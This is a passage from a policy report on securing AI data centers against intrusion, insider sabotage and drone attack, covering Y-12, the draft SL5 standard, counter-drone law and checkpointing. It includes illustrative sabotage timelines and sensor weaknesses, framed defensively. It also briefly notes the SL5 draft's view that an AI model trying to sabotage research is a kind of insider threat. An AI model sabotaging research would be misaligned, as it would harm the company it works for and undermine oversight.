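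One remedy is to raise an alarm only if both sensors in a zone respond within ten seconds of each other. If the sensors' false alarms are independent, the control room will then receive one about every six weeks. The real number would be higher, because wind or an animal can set off both sensors at once. Requiring both to respond also lowers the chance of detection. If each sensor responds to an intruder nine times in ten, both respond only 81 percent of the time, while at least one responds 99 percent of the time. A sensible compromise is to check the camera picture whenever one sensor responds and to send guards immediately whenever both do.

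This depends on the cameras working. If checking the screen takes 30 seconds, assessing 200 alarms takes 100 minutes a day, which one operator can manage. If the cameras in 20 zones are broken, guards have to drive out for 40 alarms a day, which takes almost seven hours at ten minutes each. Assessing a real intrusion in those zones also takes ten minutes instead of half a minute, which gives the intruder more time.

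Y-12 relied heavily on "compensatory measures", such as sending a guard in place of a broken device. Federal officials said they could not make the contractor repair equipment while such a measure was in place, and one official admitted that some measures could become permanent. Y-12 classified its cameras as "security significant", a lower priority than "critical", so repairs could wait. DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas classified its cameras as critical. Y-12's maintenance staff were also busy installing an $85 million security upgrade, so the list of broken equipment grew. Managers received that list every day, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the failures.

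Data center owners can avoid some of this when they choose a site. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (2026) recommends involving security staff before buying or leasing land, and choosing sites that can meet the standards without relying too much on compensating measures.

### What Y-12 changed

Y-12 reclassified the cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and began repairing them, but one repaired camera failed again within days. The site also took steps to reduce false alarms, started building more barriers around the uranium store and cancelled a plan to cut 70 guard positions. Separate contractors had managed the sensors and the guards, so NNSA put both under the company that operated the site. NNSA also temporarily suspended nuclear operations and gave that company 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract.

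Kirk Garland, the guard who first responded to the break-in, had 30 years of experience and lost his job within two weeks. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that he was the one person who did his job. The inspector general is much more critical of Garland, but the cameras had failed and the patrols had ended long before anyone called him.

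Y-12's assessments of its own security had also been unreliable. NNSA based its high ratings on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, after the break-in, an outside inspector found a copy of a test the guards were due to take the next day. It was in the patrol vehicle of the guard company official who was escorting him. The inspector general had already found in 2004 that two guards had seen the computer simulations for a performance test beforehand, and in 2005 that guards had signed for training they never received.

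Three years after the break-in, the DOE Office of Inspector General examined the site again in *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes an inspector general's finding that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without meeting NNSA's requirement to integrate the site's security and access controls.

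### From RAND's scale to a draft standard

Data center companies increasingly worry about physical attacks. In a survey cited in American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61 percent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that the FBI is contacting more operators and that some sites have bought robot dogs. It also quotes a vendor who describes "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, though the vendor has a commercial interest in saying so.

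The research organization RAND (2024) set out the best-known security scale for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from government and industry. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a more capable attacker. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3 at the time. An SL5 system could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions.

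RAND's report covers only the theft or copying of a model's weights and explicitly excludes protecting a model's integrity and availability. A company could therefore, in principle, reach RAND's SL5 and still be easy to put out of operation.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies can build to. Its participants include AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse the standard. An unofficial web copy marked as updated on June 4 is still numbered 0.1.

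The draft is written as additions to a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

The attacker in its threat model has the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to prepare, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect hostile states to want either to obtain a system that can do this or to prevent a rival from having one, and the second aim is a motive for sabotage. Unlike RAND, they include integrity and availability among the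 things to protect.

### Zones, doors and vetting

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every machine with network access to protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Within the protected network, Weight Enclaves isolate the machines that work directly with the model's weights.

The rules for Red Zones come from ICD 705, a directive on rooms where American agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous enclosure without windows, apart from any that safety codes require. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Metal shielding keeps radio signals in, so nobody outside can reconstruct what the machines are doing.

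People enter and leave through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that cannot both be open at once. Sensors inside detect a second person trying to follow the first, and each person must prove their identity in more than one way.

Five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, determine how thoroughly the company checks its staff. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The stricter obligations come in at these levels:

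| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Anyone else needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules mean that a repair by a supplier's technician takes three people, two of them with the highest clearance.

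Y-12's history suggests that escorts matter most during construction. In 2005, the inspector general found that 16 foreign construction workers had repeatedly entered the site with false documents. At AI data centers, builders often work next to halls that are already running.

### Testing the 5- and 15-minute limits

The draft sets two limits for the response to an alarm, both taken from ICD 705. Guards have 5 minutes if secret material is out in the open, and 15 if the room is empty and the material is locked in approved containers. The longer limit is justified because a thief needs time to break into a container. A saboteur can damage a rack without opening one, so an AI data hall looks more like the 5-minute case, although the draft does not assign it to either.

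The timed model compares these limits with the time a saboteur still needs after the first assessed alarm. The times in the table are illustrative.

| First assessed alarm | Target | Time still needed | Response in 5 minutes | Response in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | Racks in a Red Zone, behind several barriers | 8 min | In time | Too late |
| Red Zone door | The same racks | 2 min | Too late | Too late |
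| Outer fence | Cooling equipment in the yard | 1 min | Too late | Too late |
| Colleague inside the Red Zone | Racks within reach | Under 1 min | Too late | Too late |

Guards can prevent the attack only in the first row, and only if they meet the shorter limit and the outer fence has a sensor. The draft requires alarms for Red Zones, but it only recommends outer layers of security and leaves their design to the owner. If the first alarm comes from the Red Zone, guards who respond within five minutes can meet the standard and still arrive after the damage has begun.

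A late response can still be useful, because wrecking a data hall by hand takes time. A 100-megawatt hall has about 1,000 racks at 100 kilowatts each. If an intruder needs two minutes to get through the Red Zone door and then disables one rack a minute, guards who arrive after 5 minutes will find 3 racks disabled, and guards who arrive after 15 will find 13. Either loss would interrupt a training run, but the owner could resume it on the remaining machines.

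Where a single act against shared power or cooling equipment could stop the whole hall, the barriers around that equipment should delay an intruder longer than those around the racks. If guards need 5 minutes to respond, the barriers between the first sensor and the equipment should hold an intruder for clearly longer than that, or the owner should divide the equipment so that losing one unit stops only part of the hall.

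A large campus needs several guard posts to meet the 5-minute limit. If assessing the alarm takes one minute and getting through the mantrap another, three minutes remain for the drive. At 30 km an hour, guards cover 1.5 km in that time, so one post can serve about 7 square kilometers at best. The UAE's planned campus of 26 square kilometers would need at least four posts. Four posts with two guards on duty at each, and five employees for every position, would require 40 guards. One central post would be enough for the 15-minute limit.

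The clearance rules could also slow the guards down. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and the draft makes no explicit exception for guards, police or firefighters. The owner would have to clear the guards to the highest level or arrange emergency access in advance.

A time limit also does not ensure that the responders can stop anyone once they arrive. That ability is called neutralization, and it is the second factor in the formula for system effectiveness. At Y-12, the first guard on the scene did not secure the area or protect his own weapon, even though the protesters had already surrendered. The draft does not specify how many guards must respond or what training they need.

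### What a second person can prevent

Even the fastest response can't stop an employee who does the damage before anyone raises an alarm. According to the American Security Project, an insider with physical access can, among other things, damage network equipment and sabotage hardware or software. An owner has to prevent these acts, or at least make sure somebody notices them.

The two-person rule does both to some extent. If each cleared employee independently has a one in a thousand chance of being a saboteur, both members of a random pair will be saboteurs only once in a million pairs. The estimate fails if one recruited the other or if employees choose their own partners, so NIST's catalog recommends that organizations consider rotating the people who share an authorization.

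The rule works best against slow or hidden sabotage, such as swapping a part or changing its settings, because the saboteur has to keep his colleague from noticing. It is weaker against someone who starts breaking things openly. The colleague can raise the alarm at once and may be able to stop him, but only after some damage has been done. The second person also has to know what a proper repair looks like. A guard who watches a technician open a server may not know whether the work is legitimate.

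The rule requires more staff. If each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster fails once in ten years, the cluster has about 27 failures a day. At 45 minutes per repair, one pair of technicians is busy for more than 20 hours a day. Covering two positions around the clock takes about ten people, instead of five for one position. All ten need the highest clearance, so the rule also doubles the number of people the company has to trust with access.

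Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is limited to sources that private employers can lawfully consult. They leave open whether such vetting, without the government's help, is good enough against a nation-state. In the draft's appendix, they also ask how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether the laws of California and Illinois allow the monitoring the draft calls for.

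*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a presentation on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, takes another approach, proposing a data center with hardly any staff on site, tight limits on what enters the building, fixed software and no network. This would remove most opportunities for insiders, but users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

The loss of chips between repairs might be tolerable. With 10,000 failures a year and one repair visit a month, about 830 chips would fail between visits. If each failure disables an eight-chip server, up to 6,700 chips, or nearly 7 percent of the cluster, would be idle just before each visit, and about half that many on average. The owner would have to supervise technicians on only a few days a month instead of every day. A cooling fault could not wait for the monthly visit, so some staff would still have to be able to reach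 the site quickly.

### Sabotage, armed assault and attack from the air

The draft covers hidden sabotage in some detail. It requires companies to inspect hardware for tampering and screen outside data for content that could corrupt a model. AI chips must reject software without a valid digital signature. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research as a kind of insider, although version 0.1 has no measures specifically against it.

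The draft SL5 standard covers physical destruction in much less detail. The owner chooses which parts of ICD 705 to apply based on whether the main concern is theft alone or also sabotage, but the draft does not specify which parts to add for sabotage. ICD 705 is also a weak basis for protecting against sabotage because it is meant to keep secrets in a room, and its shielding and soundproofing do little to protect a chiller.

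Some of the most important questions are in the appendix, including how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones may share, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The answers will largely determine how much an attacker can disable at once, and they are hard to change after construction. Another question concerns the encryption devices on the links between sites, which block all traffic when they fail. This protects secrets, but a single fault can cut off a site that has no spare devices. The draft's limits on outgoing data also make it harder to copy a training run to a safe location.

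Under the draft, the company's security chief or site security manager certifies that the facility meets the standard. In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Y-12 is a reason to doubt that it does. Government officials reviewed the site's security, but they relied on the contractors' reports and rated it highly until the night of the break-in. An outside team that sets off alarms without notice and times the response would provide better evidence than a certificate.

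The draft lists "physical intrusion" as an attack method, but none of its controls deals with an armed group. It does not require armed guards or vehicle barriers, and it has no plan for holding out until the police arrive. This gap may be tolerable for theft, because a state that steals a model would usually want to keep the theft secret. A state that wants to destroy a data center has less need for secrecy, and private guards could not be expected to win open combat against the attacker in the threat model.

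Other standards do not yet fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends building on an existing set of controls, as the SL5 Task Force has done, until an AI-specific standard exists. In July 2026, NIST published its own draft for AI data centers (Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*). It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, and the staff to a later initiative.

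The SL5 draft has no controls against attack from the air either. It requires a closed ceiling over every Red Zone to keep intruders out and signals in, but doesn't require the ceiling to withstand an explosion. It also has no provisions for drone detection, nets, or warnings from the armed forces. A building could meet every physical requirement in version 0.1 and be no better protected against a drone than Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

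## Who may stop a drone over an American data center

The owner of an American data center may track an approaching drone but may not jam it or shoot it down. Four federal departments may do so in certain circumstances, and since July 2026 state and local police with special training may too. A small drone launched nearby can arrive less than two minutes after a sensor first detects it, so the site is defended only if someone with this authority is already there.

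### Detecting and identifying a small drone

Stopping a drone at a single site takes four steps. A sensor detects something in the air, a guard or a program identifies it, a person with legal authority decides whether it is a threat, and the defender jams it, takes over its controls or destroys it. In *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, an article for the industry outlet Autonomy Global, Ernst warns that no single type of sensor detects every drone.

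Published official test results are hard to find, so the ranges below are rough figures for a small quadcopter (a drone with four rotors). Most of the sources of error listed here come from Ernst.

| Sensor | Rough range | Warning at 20 m/s | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | 1–3 km | 50–150 s | Drones that do not broadcast |
| Radar | 1–5 km | 50–250 s | Blocked view, birds, reflections from the surroundings |
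| Camera, daylight or infrared | 0.5–2 km | 25–100 s | Fog, rain, blocked view |
| Microphone | 0.2–0.5 km | 10–25 s | Background noise |

Most drones in the United States must broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a license plate. It helps a guard recognize a surveyor or a hobbyist, but an attacker is likely to leave it off.

Radar can detect a drone that transmits nothing. Its signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the range grows only with the fourth root of the area that reflects it:

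range ∝ ⁴√(reflecting area)

A radar that can detect a light aircraft with a reflecting area of 1 square meter at 20 km can detect a drone with a reflecting area of 0.01 square meters at about 6.3 km. Many birds reflect about as much as a small drone, so making the radar more sensitive also produces more false alarms.

A camera can show whether the object is a bird, but only if it points in the right direction. With a 60-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a 35 cm drone 2 km away is less than a third of a pixel wide. Zoomed in to 2 degrees, the drone is about 10 pixels wide, which may be enough to recognize it but not to tell whether it carries anything. At that zoom, the camera's view is only about 70 meters wide at the drone's distance, so the camera has to be aimed using radar data.

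Microphones are poorly suited to data centers because the chillers and fans outside the halls drown out the sound of a small drone. The microphones would have to be placed well away from the buildings, preferably outside the fence.

### Why the owner may not act

Several federal criminal laws limit how a data center owner can stop a drone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). The laws against destroying or seizing an aircraft may also apply to drones, so shooting one down can be a crime even over the owner's own land. Taking over a drone's controls may count as computer hacking. Section 333 of the Communications Act restricts jamming by prohibiting willful interference with licensed or authorized radio communications.

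Drone detection also has legal limits. Radar and cameras do not intercept communications, but a sensor that intercepts the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretap laws. Ernst calls detection legal without mentioning this risk. An owner should get legal advice before buying such a sensor.

The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy had authority to act against drones before 2026, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). They lack the people and equipment to handle the number of drones, as two of them acknowledged in July. By June 20, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone flights into restricted airspace at American venues during the soccer World Cup.

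Congress therefore extended the authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Trained officers may track, disrupt, seize or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat. The passage quoted in Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) does not name data centers, but it covers critical infrastructure and "people, facilities, and assets" in general, so police should not have to prove that a data center is critical before they protect it.

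State and local agencies' authority to stop drones ends on December 31, 2031, unless Congress extends it, according to an order by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026).

### What police need before they can use it

The Justice and Homeland Security departments set the conditions in a rule that took effect on July 1. It creates two certificates. Officers can earn the first, for detecting drones and warning their pilots, in a free online course. The second, for stopping drones, normally requires a two-week residential course at an FBI training center in Alabama. An officer with only the first certificate may not stop a drone even in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

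By July 1, the FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. The country has more than 18,500 police and prison agencies, according to *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck* (Rohlfing, 2026). Philip Rohlfing, a US Navy officer writing in a personal capacity, notes that the first class graduated only in November 2025 and expects the pace to increase.

Training would have to increase a great deal. Staffing one position day and night takes about five officers, so one position at each of 100 large data centers would require 500. The center averaged about eight graduates a month until July. At that rate, training 500 officers would take more than five years, nearly until the authority expires, and the center also has to train officers for stadiums, prisons and airports in that time.

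Rohlfing proposes that the FBI train instructors, who would then teach the same course in their own states. Standards could slip in some states, but he answers that the federal government already sets the standards for emergency management training and leaves the teaching to the states. Uneven training on jammers could affect people far beyond the site, so federal examiners would need to keep checking the graduates.

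Equipment also needs approval. The government keeps one list of approved technologies and another of approved models. Until the model list includes models of a given type, police may use any product of that type if its manufacturer has trained them on it. But the FCC's temporary permission to transmit covers only listed models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). A police force with an unlisted jammer would need separate permission from the FCC to use it.

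The FCC granted that temporary permission on July 2 for 180 days. Counted from that date, it expires on December 29, 2026, unless the FCC extends or replaces it. If it lapses, a police force could have trained officers and an approved jammer but no right to use it.

### One hundred seconds

The small drone in the earlier example is detected 2 km away and flies at 20 meters per second, so the defender has 100 seconds to respond. The table below compares two responses, using illustrative times. In the first, guards call the police, who take ten minutes to drive to the site, the shorter of the two estimates for Metcalf. In the second, a certified officer with an approved jammer is already in the site's control room.

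| Step | Police drive to the site | Officer already on site |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the drone | 0 s | 0 s |
| Guard confirms an unknown drone on camera | 30 s | 30 s |
| Officer hears about it | 90 s | 35 s |
| Officer is at the controls | 690 s | 35 s |
| Officer judges the threat credible | 710 s | 55 s |
| Jammer is on | 715 s | 60 s |
| **Drone reaches the site** | **100 s** | **100 s** |

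The police who drive to the site switch on their jammer more than ten minutes too late. Halving the drive to five minutes would still leave them 315 seconds late. They could succeed only if the radar detected the drone more than 14 km away, far beyond the range of any sensor in the first table.

When an officer on site turns on the jammer, the drone is still 800 meters and 40 seconds away. That leaves little time, and jamming is useless against a drone that does not depend on radio signals. But of the two cases, this is the only one in which the authority Congress gave the police could make a difference.

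The 20 seconds the officer takes to decide may be the hardest to shorten. The July rule requires a credible threat, judged from all the circumstances, and a proportionate response. At 800 meters, a drone carrying explosives can look the same as one carrying a camera.

### What to arrange beforehand

A police department can complete most of the paperwork long before a drone appears. Every operation to stop drones needs a written plan that a senior official has signed and a lawyer has approved. Police must also announce the operation at least 30 days ahead and submit the plan at least 7 days ahead, which is possible for a scheduled event like a football game but not for a surprise attack. Critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan that lasts up to 365 days, and an owner who wants police protection should ask for one.

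The owner and the police can also save seconds in the control room. A list of expected flights, such as the owner's inspection drones and the builders' survey drones, lets the guards rule these out at once. A direct line to the police and a shared camera feed avoid the delay of an emergency call. The owner and the police can also agree in advance which signs make a threat credible, such as a drone without Remote ID flying straight at the cooling equipment, although the officer still has to judge each case.

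They cannot arrange the officer's presence by telephone. Five officers at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year, very little for a site worth billions. A small town may not have five officers to spare, but the July rule allows agencies to help one another, so several towns with data centers could share a team. The owner could offer to pay, if state and local law allow it.

Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article from October, recommends involving the police chief or sheriff before a data center is built. It also recommends that police, firefighters and the operator settle who can authorize emergency access and who knows which services depend on the site, and that officers learn why the facility is important before they arrive at the gate.

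An owner can take other protective measures without the police. Ernst lists tensioned cables over cooling equipment, mesh cages around generators and concrete enclosures for critical power equipment. Ernst notes that most such measures need no regulatory approval. A concrete enclosure may still need an ordinary building permit. Guards can also use the 100 seconds to call people indoors without first deciding whether the drone is hostile.

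### Flight restrictions over data centers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026), proposed on May 6, names data centers. It would let owners of critical facilities apply for a zone that most drones may not enter. In 2016, Congress ordered the FAA to create such a process. As far as is publicly known, the FAA has not issued a final rule.

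A data center would be eligible for a restriction if its loss could debilitate national security, defense or critical government operations, or several other sectors regionally or nationwide. Large internet exchange points and data centers located with them would also qualify. A cluster that only trains AI models may fail these tests, because hospitals and banks keep working when a training run stops. Its owner might instead get a restriction for the power supply, since the proposal also covers power plants of at least 500 megawatts and substations of at least 500 kilovolts, or 345 kilovolts in most of Texas.

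Applicants would have to describe drone flights over their site, what a drone could damage and how they had already protected the site. The public would then have at least 30 days to comment. Some drone operators who meet FAA safety rules could still cross the zone if they notified the facility, broadcast Remote ID and left as quickly as practicable.

A restriction would reduce the number of harmless drones near a data center. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, also expects it to reduce unauthorized flights. It would not stop an attacker, and the proposal gives owners no new right to detect or interfere with drones. Suppose a site has 200 harmless drone flights nearby each year and one attack every ten years, or 2,000 harmless flights for each attack. If the restriction prevented nine out of ten of the harmless flights, there would be 200 for each attack.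 An unknown drone would still very probably be harmless, but an officer with 20 seconds to judge it would have more reason to be suspicious.

Nine out of ten may be optimistic, because many pilots flew into restricted airspace at the World Cup even though it was one of the most publicized events of the year.

### Interceptors for sale

Companies have begun offering data centers their own active defense. Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, plans to keep interceptor drones in sealed containers at a customer's site, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). When sensors identify a hostile drone, an interceptor would launch automatically through the container's lid and navigate by camera, without needing satellite signals.

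The company has announced the four-rotor Hunter, meant for slow, low-flying drones nearby, and the jet-powered Sable, meant for fast targets farther away. It planned trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026. ServerNews reports no test results, and Ernst's advice to try any system at the customer's own site before buying applies here too.

An American data center could not lawfully use such an interceptor on its own authority. Hiring the company as a police contractor would not make it lawful, because only officers and employees of the agencies can be certified under the July rule. Automatic launch also conflicts with the rule, because a certified person has to judge the threat first. For now, the more likely customers are government agencies and owners in countries with different laws.

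### Whether private guards should have the authority

The argument for giving guards this authority is that they are already at the site when the drone appears, while in the illustrative timeline an officer who has to drive there arrives almost ten minutes after it. Very few police forces have certified officers, and Ernst expects that broad local capability is still years away. Data center owners could pay for the training and equipment themselves.

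*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that technology companies have no armies or air defenses. That is a strong argument for leaving long-range drones and missiles to the armed forces, but a weaker one for leaving them a quadcopter launched from a nearby road, because they are unlikely to reach it in 100 seconds.

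One objection to letting private guards stop drones is the danger to other aircraft. Some jammers block satellite navigation, which helicopters and airliners also use. Under the July rule, police have five minutes after switching on a counter-drone system to notify air traffic control. This lets them act quickly, but an airliner approaching at 70 meters per second covers 21 km in that time. To reduce this danger, police have to coordinate with the FAA before an operation, and private guards would need to do the same.

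Debris is a problem even if the interception works. If a drone flying at 20 meters per second loses power at a height of 100 meters, it travels about 90 meters farther before it hits the ground, ignoring air resistance. An interceptor launched 60 seconds into the timeline and flying at 50 meters per second would meet the drone about 570 meters from the site. At many sites that is outside the fence, so the debris could fall on a road or a neighbor's house.

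Jamming can also cut off phones and other radio equipment nearby. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, raised this problem in August when it asked the FCC to reconsider its July decisions. It wants the FCC to start with a monitored pilot program, make clear that jamming must not disrupt lawful users, and require police to notify or coordinate with affected companies before deploying a jammer. It also wants someone on call who can shut the jammer off immediately.

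CTIA has a commercial interest in protecting its members' frequencies, but its legal objection is serious. The FCC reasoned that police who follow the federal program share the federal government's immunity from the ban on interference. CTIA replies that only agents of the federal government can share that immunity, and that Congress could have exempted the police but did not. If CTIA is right, private guards have an even weaker claim to immunity, and Congress would have to give them the authority explicitly.

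Mistakes would also add up. If 100 data centers each had 200 harmless drone flights a year and guards wrongly stopped 1 percent, they would bring down 200 drones a year. Some would belong to journalists or to neighbors who oppose the data center. The July rule forbids police to use their powers solely to disrupt people exercising their free-speech rights, and a company's guards would need a similar limit.

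A narrower change could save most of the time without giving guards the final decision. The owner would install approved equipment, and a certified police officer in a regional control room would watch the sensor data and decide whether to use the equipment. One officer could cover several sites, which would also ease the shortage of training places. If the connection added 5 seconds, the officer would still have 35 seconds left in the timeline. Federal agencies would have to confirm that the July rule allows this arrangement. An attack on several sites at once could also overwhelm a single officer.

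### Who is responsible

Data center owners largely set their own requirements for physical security. As of April, the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new ones, according to Bloomberg Government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had planned to study how data center failures could spread to other sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work.

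On April 29, 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed whether the federal government is properly organized to defend data centers. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one responsible agency, and data centers have no sector of their own. Some witnesses suggested giving them one, according to CyberScoop. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told the subcommittee that the security of data centers deserves as much attention as the debates about building them.

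The witnesses also included representatives of telecom, space and information technology groups (Nimitz Tech, 2026). The groups' members would gain from a clear government contact but might also face new obligations. In November, the CSIS analysis *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) again called on policymakers to consider protecting the buildings.

Britain designated data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but the designation alone does not let their owners jam drones, because the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio communications a crime. As in the United States, the power to interfere lies with public authorities. A 2021 law extended police powers against drones and lets police interfere with a drone's radio signals to prevent certain offenses if a senior officer authorizes it.

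A separate American sector for data centers could give owners one agency to call about threats, standards and military warnings, but it would not put a certified officer in the control room. To do that, Congress or the federal departments would have to change who can be certified, or the owner and the local police would have to agree to station an officer there permanently.

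## Saving a training run when its site is lost

When nobody can stop an attack, operators may still have seconds, minutes or hours to save a training run. They can't move the chips in that time, but they can send the state of the run to another site over a cable. Whether the transfer finishes in time depends mostly on what the company did before the alarm.

### Ordinary failures and Young's formula

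*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the best-known record of how often a large training run stops. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, and the run was interrupted 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78 percent of them. The chips still did useful training more than 90 percent of the time, and significant manual intervention was needed only three times.

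Checkpoints let a training run resume after a failure, although the GPUs have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. A checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the position in the training data, and the running averages that the optimizer (the program that adjusts the parameters) uses to set the size of each adjustment. These averages take up most of the space. Leaving them out can make training erratic when it resumes, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

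Saving too often wastes time on saves, and saving too rarely wastes more work at each failure. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974, and Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. If each save holds up training for a time S, failures come every M on average, and T is the interval between saves, then

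share of time lost = S/T + T/(2M)

S/T is the time spent saving. T/(2M) is the time spent repeating work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. Reloading takes extra time, but the interval does not change it. The sum is smallest when both shares are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2 × S × M)

If each save takes 1 minute and failures come 180 minutes apart, the best interval between saves is √360, or about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 10.5 percent of its time. Saving once an hour would raise the loss to about 18 percent, and saving every 5 minutes would raise it to about 21 percent.

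Meta lost less than 10 percent in total, so its saves probably idled the chips for less than a minute each. Saxena and colleagues point out that most of a save can run in the background while training continues, so S includes only the seconds the chips are idle. If that is 5 seconds, the best interval in the example falls to about 5.5 minutes and the loss to 3 percent.

Operators often save less frequently than the formula recommends. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes as a typical interval. On a 504-GPU cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a save took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The actual interval was 134 minutes, which only increased the lost time from 1.3 to 2.2 percent of the run. Reloading after a stop took another 33 minutes on average.

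### Recovery on larger clusters

Failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training.

One method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the others continue. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from a healthy one. In a test on about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the interruption from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80 percent. A test with only 256 GPUs found no significant loss in the model's quality.

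Other engineers have made saves faster or more frequent. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a way to save after every training step. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps frequent, compressed updates in a server's own memory and in a neighboring server's, and sends full copies to remote storage less often. In tests on only 16 GPUs, it recovered from software failures 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as older systems.

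Storage has also become fast. In a 2026 benchmark, one system wrote the checkpoint of a simulated 1.25-trillion-parameter model in under 18 seconds, according to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*. The system's manufacturer ran the test, and the industry group MLCommons audited it.

### Copies in the same building

Most of these methods protect a run against the loss of a chip, a server or a rack. Han and colleagues put the second copy in the same rack as the first, because the connection is fast and whole racks rarely fail. If a rack fails, only the remote storage can restore the run. But "remote" here means only that the storage is outside the servers' own memory. It can be in the next room, where it could be lost along with the site.

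ByteDance stopped relying on remote storage for its checkpoints because faults in that storage had interrupted training (*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025)). Its servers back up each other's checkpoints instead. This is a sensible protection against ordinary failures, but a fire that spreads through the hall would destroy the originals and the backups together. Some Amazon and Yandex customers lost data in 2026 for the same reason.

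Meta's method comes closer to protecting a run against an attack, because it places the groups in different buildings. If 16 groups were split equally among four buildings and a drone destroyed one, the other 12 groups could in principle continue at three-quarters of the speed. But the buildings have to be near each other to share a fast network, and one damaged substation might cut power to all four. The copies in memory would then be lost, and the run would have to resume from the last state that Meta saved to storage, which it does every 100 steps, or roughly every half hour. That storage would have to be off campus to survive an attack on the whole site.

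### Sending 16 terabytes away

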